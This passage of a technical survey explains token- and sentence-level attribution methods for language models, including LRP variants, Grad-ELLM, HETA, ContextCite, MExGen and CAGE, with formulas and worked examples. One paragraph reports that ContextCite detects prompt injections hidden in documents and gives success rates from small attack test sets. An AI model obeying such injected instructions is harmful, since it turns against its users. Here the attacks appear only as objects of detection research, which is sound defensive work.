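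Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector fixes that, but a long vector can still lower the logit of the chosen token or leave it unchanged. In the upper layers, the hidden state at "plot" also contains information from the words before it, so a large weight on that position may reflect the influence of "film". Attention rollout is meant to trace such indirect influence by multiplying attention matrices across layers. It still uses only the weights, so it ignores the direction of the value vectors and the effect of the feed-forward networks.

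Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) raise similar objections in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They cite earlier work by Jain and Wallace, who found that attention weights can often change without much effect on the prediction. Attention weights show where information could have come from, but an analyst needs other evidence that that information affected the output.

### Splitting a logit into token contributions

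One way to take direction into account is to measure what each attention contribution adds to the logit. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, do this with a method called ALTI-Logit. Each attention step and feed-forward network adds its output to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is a sum. The logit of token $w$ is the product of that sum with the token's output vector $u_w$, and it splits in the same way (leaving out constant terms):

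$$z_w = x^0\cdot u_w+\sum_{l}\sum_{j} a_j^{\,l}\cdot u_w+\sum_l m^{\,l}\cdot u_w$$

Here $x^0$ is the embedding at the last position, $a_j^{\,l}$ is the vector that attention in layer $l$ brings in from position $j$, and $m^{\,l}$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward network.

The method then divides each position's contribution among the input tokens whose information is mixed into its hidden state. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the hidden states at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The method estimates that "upon" makes up half of the first hidden state and a quarter of the second, so "upon" receives $10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$.

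This method requires a forward pass and some matrix arithmetic, but no gradients. On GPT-2 and other small models of its time, the contrastive version usually ranked the word that determines a grammatical choice higher than gradient or erasure methods did. For instance, it correctly attributed the choice of "has" over "have" to the subject "report". Tracing information back to the input tokens helped most when the determining word was far from the predicted word.

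The method doesn't divide the feed-forward terms among the tokens, although these terms also depend on them. This is a serious gap, because Ferrando and colleagues found that feed-forward networks help the model choose grammatical words. The method also takes the attention weights as given. If a prompt lists several people's jobs and then asks about Anna's, the name in the question determines which job the model looks up, but the method credits the position the answer came from and gives the name no credit for directing attention there.

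### Passing relevance backwards through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) covers the feed-forward networks as well. It treats the logit as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the model, layer by layer, while trying to keep the total constant. At a linear step $z_j=\sum_i w_{ij}x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}x_i}{z_j}\,R_j$$

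If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output with relevance 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. An activation function such as ReLU, which acts on each number separately, passes the relevance through unchanged.

Researchers first used LRP to score the pixels of images. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers, but only to score attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step), so it did not carry relevance back to the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers also did not redistribute relevance through feed-forward networks. LRP is difficult to apply to attention because attention contains a softmax and multiplies quantities that both depend on the tokens. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, which has one rule for the softmax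 and another for the multiplication.

The softmax turns raw attention scores $x_i$ into weights $s_i$. Its derivatives are $\partial s_j/\partial x_i=s_j(\delta_{ij}-s_i)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Replacing the softmax with its linear approximation at the actual scores gives

$$R(x_i)=x_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose also that the larger weight receives a relevance of 1 and the smaller receives none. The score of 2 then receives $2\times(1-0.88)=0.24$, and the score of 0 receives nothing. The remaining 0.76 goes to the constant term of the linear approximation and reaches no token.

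For a matrix product $O_{jp}=\sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, such as attention weights times value vectors, every term has two factors. Giving the full term to both would double the total relevance, so AttnLRP gives each factor half:

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}),\qquad R(V_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient way to apply these rules together. It multiplies the input by a modified gradient, computed with changed derivatives at activation functions, attention and normalisation. This needs one backward pass, like an ordinary gradient.

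Dividing by $O_{jp}$ can produce very large relevance values when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.9 give an output of 0.1, so they receive 50 and −49 times the output's relevance. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to limit this.

The equal split is also a convention. If the product $abc$ has relevance 8, a program that computes $(ab)c$ gives 4 to $c$ and 2 each to $a$ and $b$, while one that computes $a(bc)$ gives 4 to $a$ and 2 each to $b$ and $c$. This can happen in attention without a softmax, where a program can multiply queries, keys and values in either order and get the same output. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for both programs because it depends only on the function they compute.

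More recent work questions LRP on other grounds. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the disagreement between LRP scores and scores from removing one input at a time, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP omits attribution to token positions.

### Combining gradients with attention

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) introduced Grad-ELLM for text generators. Grad-ELLM also uses one backward pass per generated token. Like ALTI-Logit, it uses the vectors that attention brings to the last position. ALTI-Logit multiplies these vectors directly by the output vector of the predicted token, whereas Grad-ELLM uses a gradient, which includes what later layers do with them.

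For each coordinate $c$ (or "channel") of the attention output $o^{(k)}$ in layer $k$, the channel weight is the derivative of the next token's logit:

$$w_c^{(k)}=\frac{\partial z}{\partial o_c^{(k)}}$$

The score for token $i$ in that layer is

$$H_i^{(k)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c^{(k)}\,\lambda_i^{(k)}\,v_{ic}^{(k)}\Big)$$

The method adds up these scores over a selection of layers and normalises the result. If $\lambda_i$ were the real attention weights, the sum inside the ReLU would estimate how much the attention contribution from position $i$ raised the logit. Huang and Chan instead use the raw similarity scores that go into the softmax, rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. They do this to avoid maps in which one or two tokens have almost all the weight.

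Rescaling can change the weights substantially. For similarities of 8, 4 and 0, the softmax weights are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. After rescaling, they are 1, 0.5 and 0. The middle token now has half the weight of the top one, although it contributed about a fiftieth as much to the model's average. The map is smoother, but part of that smoothness comes from the rescaling and not from the model's computation.

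The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so Grad-ELLM can't show evidence against a token. It also credits each value vector to the token at its position, even in upper layers where the hidden state mixes information from many tokens. In Huang and Chan's tests on Llama and Mistral, Grad-ELLM did well when high-scoring tokens were removed, but no method was consistently best when they were kept.

### Sensitivity of the whole distribution

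Jacobian Scopes, Liu and colleagues' method with three possible targets, doesn't use attention weights. Let $y$ be the final hidden state, $x_t$ the embedding of token $t$, and $J_t=\partial y/\partial x_t$ the matrix of derivatives between them. Computing the whole matrix would require a backward pass for every coordinate of $y$, often thousands. Liu and colleagues instead choose one direction $v$ in the space of hidden states and compute

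$$\mathrm{Influence}_t=\lVert v^{\top}J_t\rVert_2$$

This gives the largest shift along $v$ that a small change to the token's embedding can produce, relative to the size of the change. One backward pass computes this for every token. In one example, that pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

To explain a single logit, $v$ is the output vector of that token. Explaining the whole next-token distribution is harder. A natural measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions before and after a small change to an embedding. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the actual input is at the bottom of a valley and the gradient is zero for every token. The first non-zero term involves second derivatives. For a change $\delta$ to the embedding,

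$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}J_t^{\top}F J_t\,\delta,\qquad F=W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W$$

where $W$ contains the output vectors and $p$ the next-token probabilities. $F$ can be calculated from the forward pass alone. Its leading eigenvector is the direction in which a small movement of the final hidden state changes the distribution most, and Liu and colleagues use this as $v$. Using 256 eigenvectors instead of one improved the rankings only slightly, at the cost of 256 backward passes.

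Liu and colleagues used the remaining target, the length of $y$, to study how Llama-3.2 continues a series of numbers. On a chaotic but patterned series, earlier stretches that resembled the latest values had the most influence. On a random walk, recent numbers generally mattered more, though the earliest tokens also had high scores, which the researchers attribute to surplus attention.

All three targets measure the effect of very small changes to the input, which can differ from the effect of removing a word. Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients at points further from the actual input, significantly outperformed them in one of the 12 comparisons, translation with Gemma-3 4B.

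### Influence that the gradient misses

A zero gradient means only that a very small change has no immediate effect. Pramanik and colleagues give the example $f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$. At $(0,0)$ both derivatives are zero, yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. Integrated Gradients with baseline $(-1,-1)$ also assigns zero to both inputs, because the function is flat along the path from the baseline to $(0,0)$.

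The output is 0 at both ends of the path, so there is no change for Integrated Gradients to attribute, though they count this as a failure of the method. The more worrying case is a function that has levelled off after rising, which is the case that motivated Integrated Gradients. A prompt might contain so much evidence for "Paris" that slightly weakening the word "France" makes no difference, even though removing it would.

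HETA tries to recover hidden influence by combining three quantities:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a gate that measures how much attention flows from token $i$ to the position making the prediction. It comes from attention rollout, weighted by the size of the value vectors, and the gates of all tokens sum to 1. $S_i$ measures the second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking the token. By default, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

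Second derivatives help where the slope is zero but the function curves, as $x^2$ does at $x=0$. They don't help in flat regions like the one in the ReLU example, where they are zero too. Pramanik and colleagues also mention the smooth function $\log(1+e^z)$, but at $z=-10$ its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. The formula they use for $S_i$ includes only second derivatives within one token's embedding. For $f=x_1x_2$ at $(0,0)$, with one number per token, it gives zero to both tokens, although the function consists entirely of their interaction. An appendix extends the definition of $S_i$ to include pairs of tokens.

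Only the masking term can therefore detect influence in a flat region, because it measures the effect of a large change by running the model again. But the gate also multiplies this term. Suppose masking one token changes the prediction greatly, with $I=2$, but its gate is 0.001. Masking another token has little effect, with $I=0.05$, but its gate is 0.3. If $S$ is zero for both, their scores are 0.001 and 0.0075, so the second token ranks well above the first even though masking the first had 40 times the effect.

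Pramanik and colleagues justify the gate by saying it limits credit to tokens with a causal path to the prediction. In a standard decoder-only model, every earlier token has such a path, so the gate mostly changes how much credit each one gets. These changes are based on attention, which Pramanik and colleagues themselves consider unreliable on its own.

The gate did help in their experiments. They replaced tokens' contributions to the hidden state at the predicting position with those from another run, then compared the effects with HETA's ranking. On GPT-J, the rank correlation was 0.78 with the gate and 0.53 without it. This test may favour the gate, because the test changes connections into the predicting position, which are close to what the gate measures. Even when the average correlation is good, an individual token with a tiny gate can get too low a score. An analyst can check for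 this by looking at the masking term separately.

HETA takes a lot of computation because it needs a masked run and several second-derivative calculations for each token. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens on a six-billion-parameter model with one A100 GPU, and give the same figure elsewhere for prompts of 1,024 tokens. These times are hard to reconcile with the method. Masking every token separately would take 512,000 forward passes for the shorter prompts, or about $3\times10^{18}$ operations, which would take nearly three hours at the GPU's peak speed. Reusing the computation for the tokens before the masked one would save only about half of that time.

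## Removing parts of the input to explain a whole response

HETA's masking term measures how much a prediction changes when one token is masked. The same idea can explain a whole response, without gradients or attention weights, when it is applied to larger units such as sentences. The analyst removes part of the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much the response has changed. Because the response is text, the analyst needs a rule for turning that change into a number.

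### Turning a changed response into a number

One option is to keep the original response and compute its probability under the altered prompt. The response's tokens are already known, so a single forward pass gives all their probabilities. The other option is to have the model generate a new response and measure how similar it is to the original. This takes a forward pass for every new token, but it works with a model that returns only text.

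Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared the two options in a framework called MExGen. For the first, they average the log-probabilities of the $\ell$ tokens of the original response $y$, given the altered prompt $x$:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

For the second, they tried five similarity measures. The simplest compares embeddings of the two texts. BERTScore matches the texts token by token, using vectors from an auxiliary language model. Two others estimate how likely an auxiliary model is to produce the original response from the new one, and the last estimates whether one text entails the other.

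In one of their illustrations, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born. It reads two sentences about her and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the second sentence, it answers that the information is not in the context, and the score falls from 1 to 0.01. If the second sentence is cut down to "Born in Houston", it answers "She was born in Houston", and the score falls to 0.4. This answer is as good as the original, but it loses more than half the score because similarity measures react to wording as well as meaning.

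On summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, the five similarity measures gave similar rankings of the parts of the input, with rank correlations from 0.68 to 0.95. Their correlations with the log-probability ranking were lower, from 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities where they are available, because the resulting rankings did well on every evaluation measure they used. BERTScore was the closest substitute. An interface that returns probabilities for only the top few tokens may not be enough, since the original response can contain tokens that become very unlikely under the altered prompt.

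Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations to 88 machine learning practitioners. 57 per cent thought the explanations based on BERTScore better described how the model wrote its summary, while 35 per cent chose those based on log-probability. The paper suggests that in some cases an analyst who has only the model's text, without log-probabilities, may lose nothing. But by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such ratings measure plausibility, so they are weak evidence for this suggestion.

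### Two sentences with the same fact

The simplest removal method is leave-one-out, which removes each sentence in turn and measures how much a score for the response drops. Suppose a context has three sentences, A, B and C. Either A or B is enough for the model to give its response, and C is irrelevant. Let the score be 1 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise. The score stays at 1 whichever sentence is removed, because at least one of A and B remains. Leave-one-out therefore gives all three sentences an attribution of 0, even though the response depends on having A or B in the context.

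Shapley values do better here. If we add the sentences to the context one at a time, whichever of A and B comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. A comes before B in half of the possible orders, so the Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0.

Another approach is to fit a linear model to the scores of all eight subsets. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal to 1 for a sentence that is present and 0 for one that is missing, least squares gives

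$$\hat F=0.25+0.5a+0.5b+0c$$

The weights are again ½, ½ and 0, but the predictions are wrong for every subset:

| Sentences present (with or without C) | True score | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 0 | 0.25 |
| A or B alone | 1 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 |

The linear model predicts that removing A from the full context will lower the score by 0.5, but removing it has no effect. Different weights can't fix this, because the effect of A depends on whether B is there. A linear model is useful only if such dependencies are rare or weak.

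### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, found that a linear model often works well for responses based on documents in the prompt. Their method, ContextCite, fits a surrogate model, which is a simple model that predicts how removing parts of the input changes the output. It has five steps:

1. Split the context into $d$ sentences.
2. Draw a random subset, keeping each sentence with probability ½. Record it as a vector $v$ with a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one removed.
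3. Delete the removed sentences and compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original response.
4. Convert the probability to $g(v)=\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, its logit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $n$ subsets, then fit a linear model to the results.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the size of the weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i)-w\cdot v_i-b\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

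The weights $w$ are the attribution scores. The logit here is a transformed probability of the whole response, not the raw score a model gives to one token. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but a linear model's predictions can fall outside that range, so the transform removes those limits. For an improbable response, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability. The two differ when the probability is near 1, where a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to the logit but only 0.1 to the log-probability.

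The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the method can use fewer subsets than there are sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 subsets. Ordinary regression would have had 99 unknowns and 32 equations, so infinitely many sets of weights would have fitted the data perfectly. LASSO tends to select solutions in which few sentences matter, and in this example two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The results for random subsets formed four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. Removing both changed the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, so the linear model described the results well.

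In theory, the number of subsets required grows in proportion to $k\log d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter. A longer context therefore requires few extra subsets if the response still depends on a handful of sentences. Repetition is a bigger problem, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information. If a fact appears in five sentences, only about one in 32 random subsets omits all five, so a sample of 32 subsets provides very little evidence that the fact matters. An analyst can check the surrogate's accuracy by testing its predictions on a few held-out subsets.

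To explain one statement in a longer response, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the preceding part of the response. It uses the same runs of the model for every statement, so explaining ten statements takes hardly more computation than explaining one. However, the scores omit any influence the context had on a statement through earlier statements.

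### Do the scores predict what removal does?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attributions with two metrics. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how much less likely the response becomes without the $k$ highest-scoring sentences:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log f(\mathbf 1)-\log f(v_{\text{top-}k})$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is the full context and $v_{\text{top-}k}$ is the context without those $k$ sentences. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores on random subsets instead. For each subset, it adds up the scores $\tau_j$ of the sentences that are present, and then computes the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the actual probabilities:

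$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\big(\{f(v_i)\},\{\tau\cdot v_i\}\big)$$

The same scores can look very different under the two metrics. In the example with sentences A, B and C, scores of ½, ½ and 0 have a top-1 drop of zero, because removing A or B leaves the other, which is sufficient. Their top-2 drop is as large as it can be. The LDS over the eight subsets is 0.82 even though every prediction is wrong, because LDS depends only on the order of the predictions.

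Cohen-Wang and colleagues benchmarked ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article (TyDi QA), questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), and news summaries (CNN DailyMail). With only 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient size and text similarity. Using up to 256 subsets could improve it further. Leave-one-out directly measures the top-1 drop, so no method can beat it on that metric, but it needs a run for every sentence, and the TyDi QA articles averaged 166 sentences. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi.

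ContextCite also had larger drops than Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values with a weighted linear fit, especially with few subsets. Kernel SHAP puts much of its weight on subsets with nearly all or nearly none of the sentences. With 98 sentences, the subsets containing exactly one sentence have 25 times the combined weight of those containing 49. Random halves of the context seem to work better when few subsets are used, at least for finding the most influential sentences.

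ContextCite had a lower LDS for single words than for sentences, but it still matched or beat the other methods at the word level on a reading comprehension dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

Suppose an article reports that unemployment fell from 6 to 5 per cent, and a model writes that unemployment rose to 6 per cent. The sentence in the article caused the statement but doesn't support it. A search for supporting evidence would find nothing, while a removal method could find the sentence that the model misread. Text can also support a statement without causing it. If a document mentions that Paris is the capital of France and a model writes this too, the model would probably have written it without the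 document, so removing the document has little effect.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive sources, which cause a model to make a statement, from corroborative sources, which support the statement. ContextCite finds contributive sources, so a low score doesn't mean that a statement lacks support. The citations that many chatbots add to their answers are usually meant to be corroborative.

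Comparing the two kinds of source can help catch mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest for one of its answers and asked it whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this separated correct from incorrect answers substantially better than giving the model the whole context. Generating a new answer from only the highest-ranked sentences also improved accuracy. The researchers point out that this can help if the model found the right sentences but misread them because of irrelevant text, but not if it relied on the wrong sentences.

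ContextCite is also good at finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. It ranked the injected text first in more than 95 per cent of successful attacks. Some of the test sets were small, with 20 handcrafted attacks in one and 22 automatically optimised attacks in another. In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire rather than to the injected text. The model refused even without the injection, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

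### Going from sentences to words

Sentence scores are often too coarse, but scoring every word of a long document takes too many model runs. MExGen therefore scores large units first and splits only the important ones. For example, it can score sentences, split the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and then score these smaller units along with the sentences left whole. With DistilBART, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences, and only if their scores were high enough relative to the others.

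For a document with 40 sentences of 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word needs 800 altered prompts. If the analyst scores the sentences first and then splits three of them into words, the two rounds need 40 and 97 altered prompts, or 137 in total. The risk is that the analyst never examines a low-scoring sentence more closely. If two sentences contain the same fact and the first round uses leave-one-out, both can score low and never be split.

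MExGen can use leave-one-out, a local version of Shapley values called L-SHAP, or a version of LIME called C-LIME. L-SHAP uses only combinations of neighbouring units. C-LIME fits a linear model, as ContextCite does, but removes at most two or three units at a time instead of about half, so the altered text stays close to the original. However, C-LIME can't detect the influence of a fact that appears in five places, since it never removes all five.

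Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested these methods by removing up to 20 per cent of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring units, and measuring the area under the curve of the resulting changes. For Llama-3-8B answering questions about short passages, the areas were 56.4 for C-LIME, 57.0 for L-SHAP and 54.9 for leave-one-out, against 38.5 for PartitionSHAP, an existing method that splits the text into spans automatically. MExGen's methods did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the better of the other two MExGen methods, partly because, for the larger models, all three used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split.

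Asking a model to explain itself was less accurate than using C-LIME. When DeepSeek-V3 ranked the parts of a news article by their importance to its own summary, the area was 13.5, compared with 14.1 for C-LIME. On a second dataset of news articles, the areas were 10.5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 12.7 for C-LIME.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Deleting text can make the input unnatural or change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

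Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace words with plausible alternatives. Their method explains one generated token at a time. In each round, it picks 30 per cent of the preceding tokens at random and replaces them with predictions from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. It then measures the fall in the target token's probability, $\Delta p$. The replaced tokens' running scores go up by

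$$\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$$

and those of all other tokens go down by the same amount. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, for instance, the change is $\log 3\approx 1.1$. Over many rounds, tokens whose replacement tends to hurt the prediction accumulate high scores. A final softmax makes every score positive, so the scores can't show that a token counted against the prediction.

The rounds continue until the target stays among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa replaces the 70 per cent of tokens with the lowest scores. The scores start out random, and the published algorithm checks this rule before the first round. If the target is so predictable that it stays in the top three whichever tokens change, the method can return the random starting scores.

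Zhao and Shan report that ReAGent was consistently more faithful than seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. One of their prompts mentions a flight to Japan and ends with "I was staying in the capital", and the expected continuation is Tokyo. Replacing "Japan" with "France" would remove evidence for Tokyo but also add evidence for Paris. ReAGent averages over many rounds because the score depends partly on which replacement is used.

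### Models that return only text

Shapley values can be computed from a model's outputs alone, so they suit models available only through an online interface. They are difficult to compute because the input has so many subsets. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier methods dealt with this problem. TokenSHAP samples subsets of the prompt's tokens, generates a response for each, and compares the new response's vocabulary with that of the original. SyntaxSHAP uses only subsets that follow the sentence's grammatical structure, but it explains only the next token.

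FeatureSHAP assigns credit to parts of the prompt larger than single tokens, such as a requirement or a block of code. Grouping 200 tokens into 8 parts reduces the number of subsets from $2^{200}$ to $2^8=256$. For requests to write code, another language model divides the prompt, and a check ensures that the parts join to form the original text. FeatureSHAP then removes parts, generates new responses and measures their similarity to the original, using BERTScore for text and a code-specific measure for programs.

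To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues added irrelevant parts to prompts and confirmed that the model's output stayed the same. FeatureSHAP gave these parts almost no credit. This is reassuring, but the test favours any method that compares outputs with and without a part, because they chose additions that would not change the output.

When the model generates new responses by sampling tokens, an analyst can mistake random variation for an effect of the removal. Vitale and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues used greedy decoding. Both choices remove most of the randomness, but the scores then describe only the model's most predictable behaviour. The scores can also change abruptly, because lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 may leave the greedy response unchanged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the chosen token and the text that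 follows. Re-scoring the original response avoids both the random variation and the abrupt changes.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, keep the sampling and measure the noise. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), replaces a token with a near neighbour in an embedding space and samples many responses to both the original and the altered prompt. It then compares the two groups using the energy distance, which for a distance $d$ between responses is

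$$E=2\,\overline{d(Y,Y')}-\overline{d(Y,Y)}-\overline{d(Y',Y')}$$

The bars denote averages, $Y$ stands for responses to the original prompt, and $Y'$ stands for responses to the altered one. Suppose responses from different groups are 0.30 apart on average, and responses from the same group are 0.20 apart. The energy distance is $0.60-0.20-0.20=0.20$. Comparing one response from each group would give about 0.30, but about 0.20 of that would exist even if the prompt had not changed.

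DBSA also reports a p-value for each token, averaged over its replacements and occurrences. An average of p-values isn't itself a valid p-value, and with dozens of tokens some will look significant by chance. These numbers are therefore better for exploration than for proof, and Rauba and colleagues present DBSA as an exploratory tool. DBSA also measures the effect of replacing a token, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" may change nothing, although deleting the word would.

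### Learning from earlier removals

ContextCite has to start again for each response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead train one surrogate model that works for new prompts. Their method, AT2, uses the attention weights that the model computes anyway while it generates the response. The score for source $s$ is

$$\tau_s=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,A_{lh}(s)$$

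where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ determine how much each head counts. AT2 learns them from a set of training examples by removing random subsets of sources and fitting the coefficients so that the scores predict the results.

Heads vary widely in how useful they are. For example, when Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of a kicker's three field goals, one head in layer 19 had high attention weights on the three numbers in the match report, while two heads in other layers had high weights on unrelated text. A plain average counts all three heads equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove text for every new example, including on models where average attention was quite inaccurate.

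The costs differ enormously. For a context of 100 sentences and 2,000 tokens, with a response of 50 tokens, the extra forward passes are roughly as follows:

| Method | Altered prompts | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| AT2, after training | 0 | 0 |
| ContextCite with 32 subsets | 32 | 32 |
| Leave-one-out on sentences, re-scoring | 100 | 100 |
| C-LIME with 10 prompts per sentence, re-scoring | 1,000 | 1,000 |
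| Shapley values for 8 parts, regenerating | 256 | 12,800 |
| DBSA on every token, 5 replacements, 20 samples each | 10,000 | 10 million |

Some passes take more compute than others. During generation, a model can reuse its earlier computation and process only one new token per pass, so the last two rows overstate the difference. ContextCite's passes can run in parallel, and its altered contexts are about half as long as the original.

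The computation needed to train AT2 depends on the number of training examples. If training took 1,000 examples with 32 subsets each, it would use as many passes as explaining 1,000 responses with ContextCite, so AT2 would save computation only when explaining more than 1,000 responses. Each model also needs its own coefficients. Because these are the same for every prompt, AT2 can give wrong attributions when a head that is usually informative attends to text that the response doesn't depend on.

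## Tracing influence through the model's own generated text

ContextCite's scores omit any influence that reaches a statement through earlier statements, and in a long chain of thought this can be most of the prompt's influence. Consider a prompt in which Tom has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6 pencils. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 6 = 30", then "Tom has 30 pencils left". Removing the 12 from the prompt while keeping both calculations may barely change the probability of the last sentence, because the model can copy the 30 from the line above. But if the 12 had been changed to 10 before the model wrote anything, it would have answered 24.

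A common workaround is to score the prompt's influence on each sentence of the response and add up the scores. The total includes the effect of the 12 on the first calculation. But the sum gives every sentence equal weight, so a step that the model abandoned can count as much as the step that led to the answer. Walker and Ewetz designed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to weight each step by its influence on the answer.

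### Adding up the paths

CAGE starts from a table $T$ like the one that Inseq produces, in which each row scores the prompt and the generated prefix for one generated token. Any attribution method can supply the scores. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\max(T_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik},0)}$$

The result is an influence graph, in which $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from token $j$ to the later token $i$. Prompt tokens have no incoming edges, so their rows in $A$ contain only zeros.

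The matrix $A$ holds direct influence, $A^2$ holds influence that passes through one intermediate token, and $A^3$ holds influence that passes through two. Walker and Ewetz add up all of them:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because edges only run forward in the text, so no path can be longer than the sequence. Take two prompt tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and two generated tokens, $g_1$ and $g_2$:

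| Influence on | from $p_1$ | from $p_2$ | from $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| $g_2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The prompt tokens $p_1$ and $p_2$ have the same direct score for $g_2$, 0.1. But $g_2$ depends mostly on $g_1$, which depends mostly on $p_1$, so the propagated scores are $0.1+0.8\times0.9=0.82$ for $p_1$ and $0.1+0.8\times0.1=0.18$ for $p_2$. A random walk gives the same numbers. It starts at $g_2$ and steps back to earlier tokens, choosing each with a probability equal to its edge weight, until it reaches the prompt, where it ends at $p_1$ 82 per cent of the time and at $p_2$ 18 per cent of the time.

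The paper also writes the calculation for token $\tau$ as $A_\tau+\sum_i A_{\tau i}A_i$, where $A_i$ is a row of the matrix. Read literally, this formula traces influence through only one intermediate token. If a third generated token drew only on $g_2$, the formula would give each prompt token 0.1 and omit the rest, while the closed form would give 0.82 and 0.18 again.

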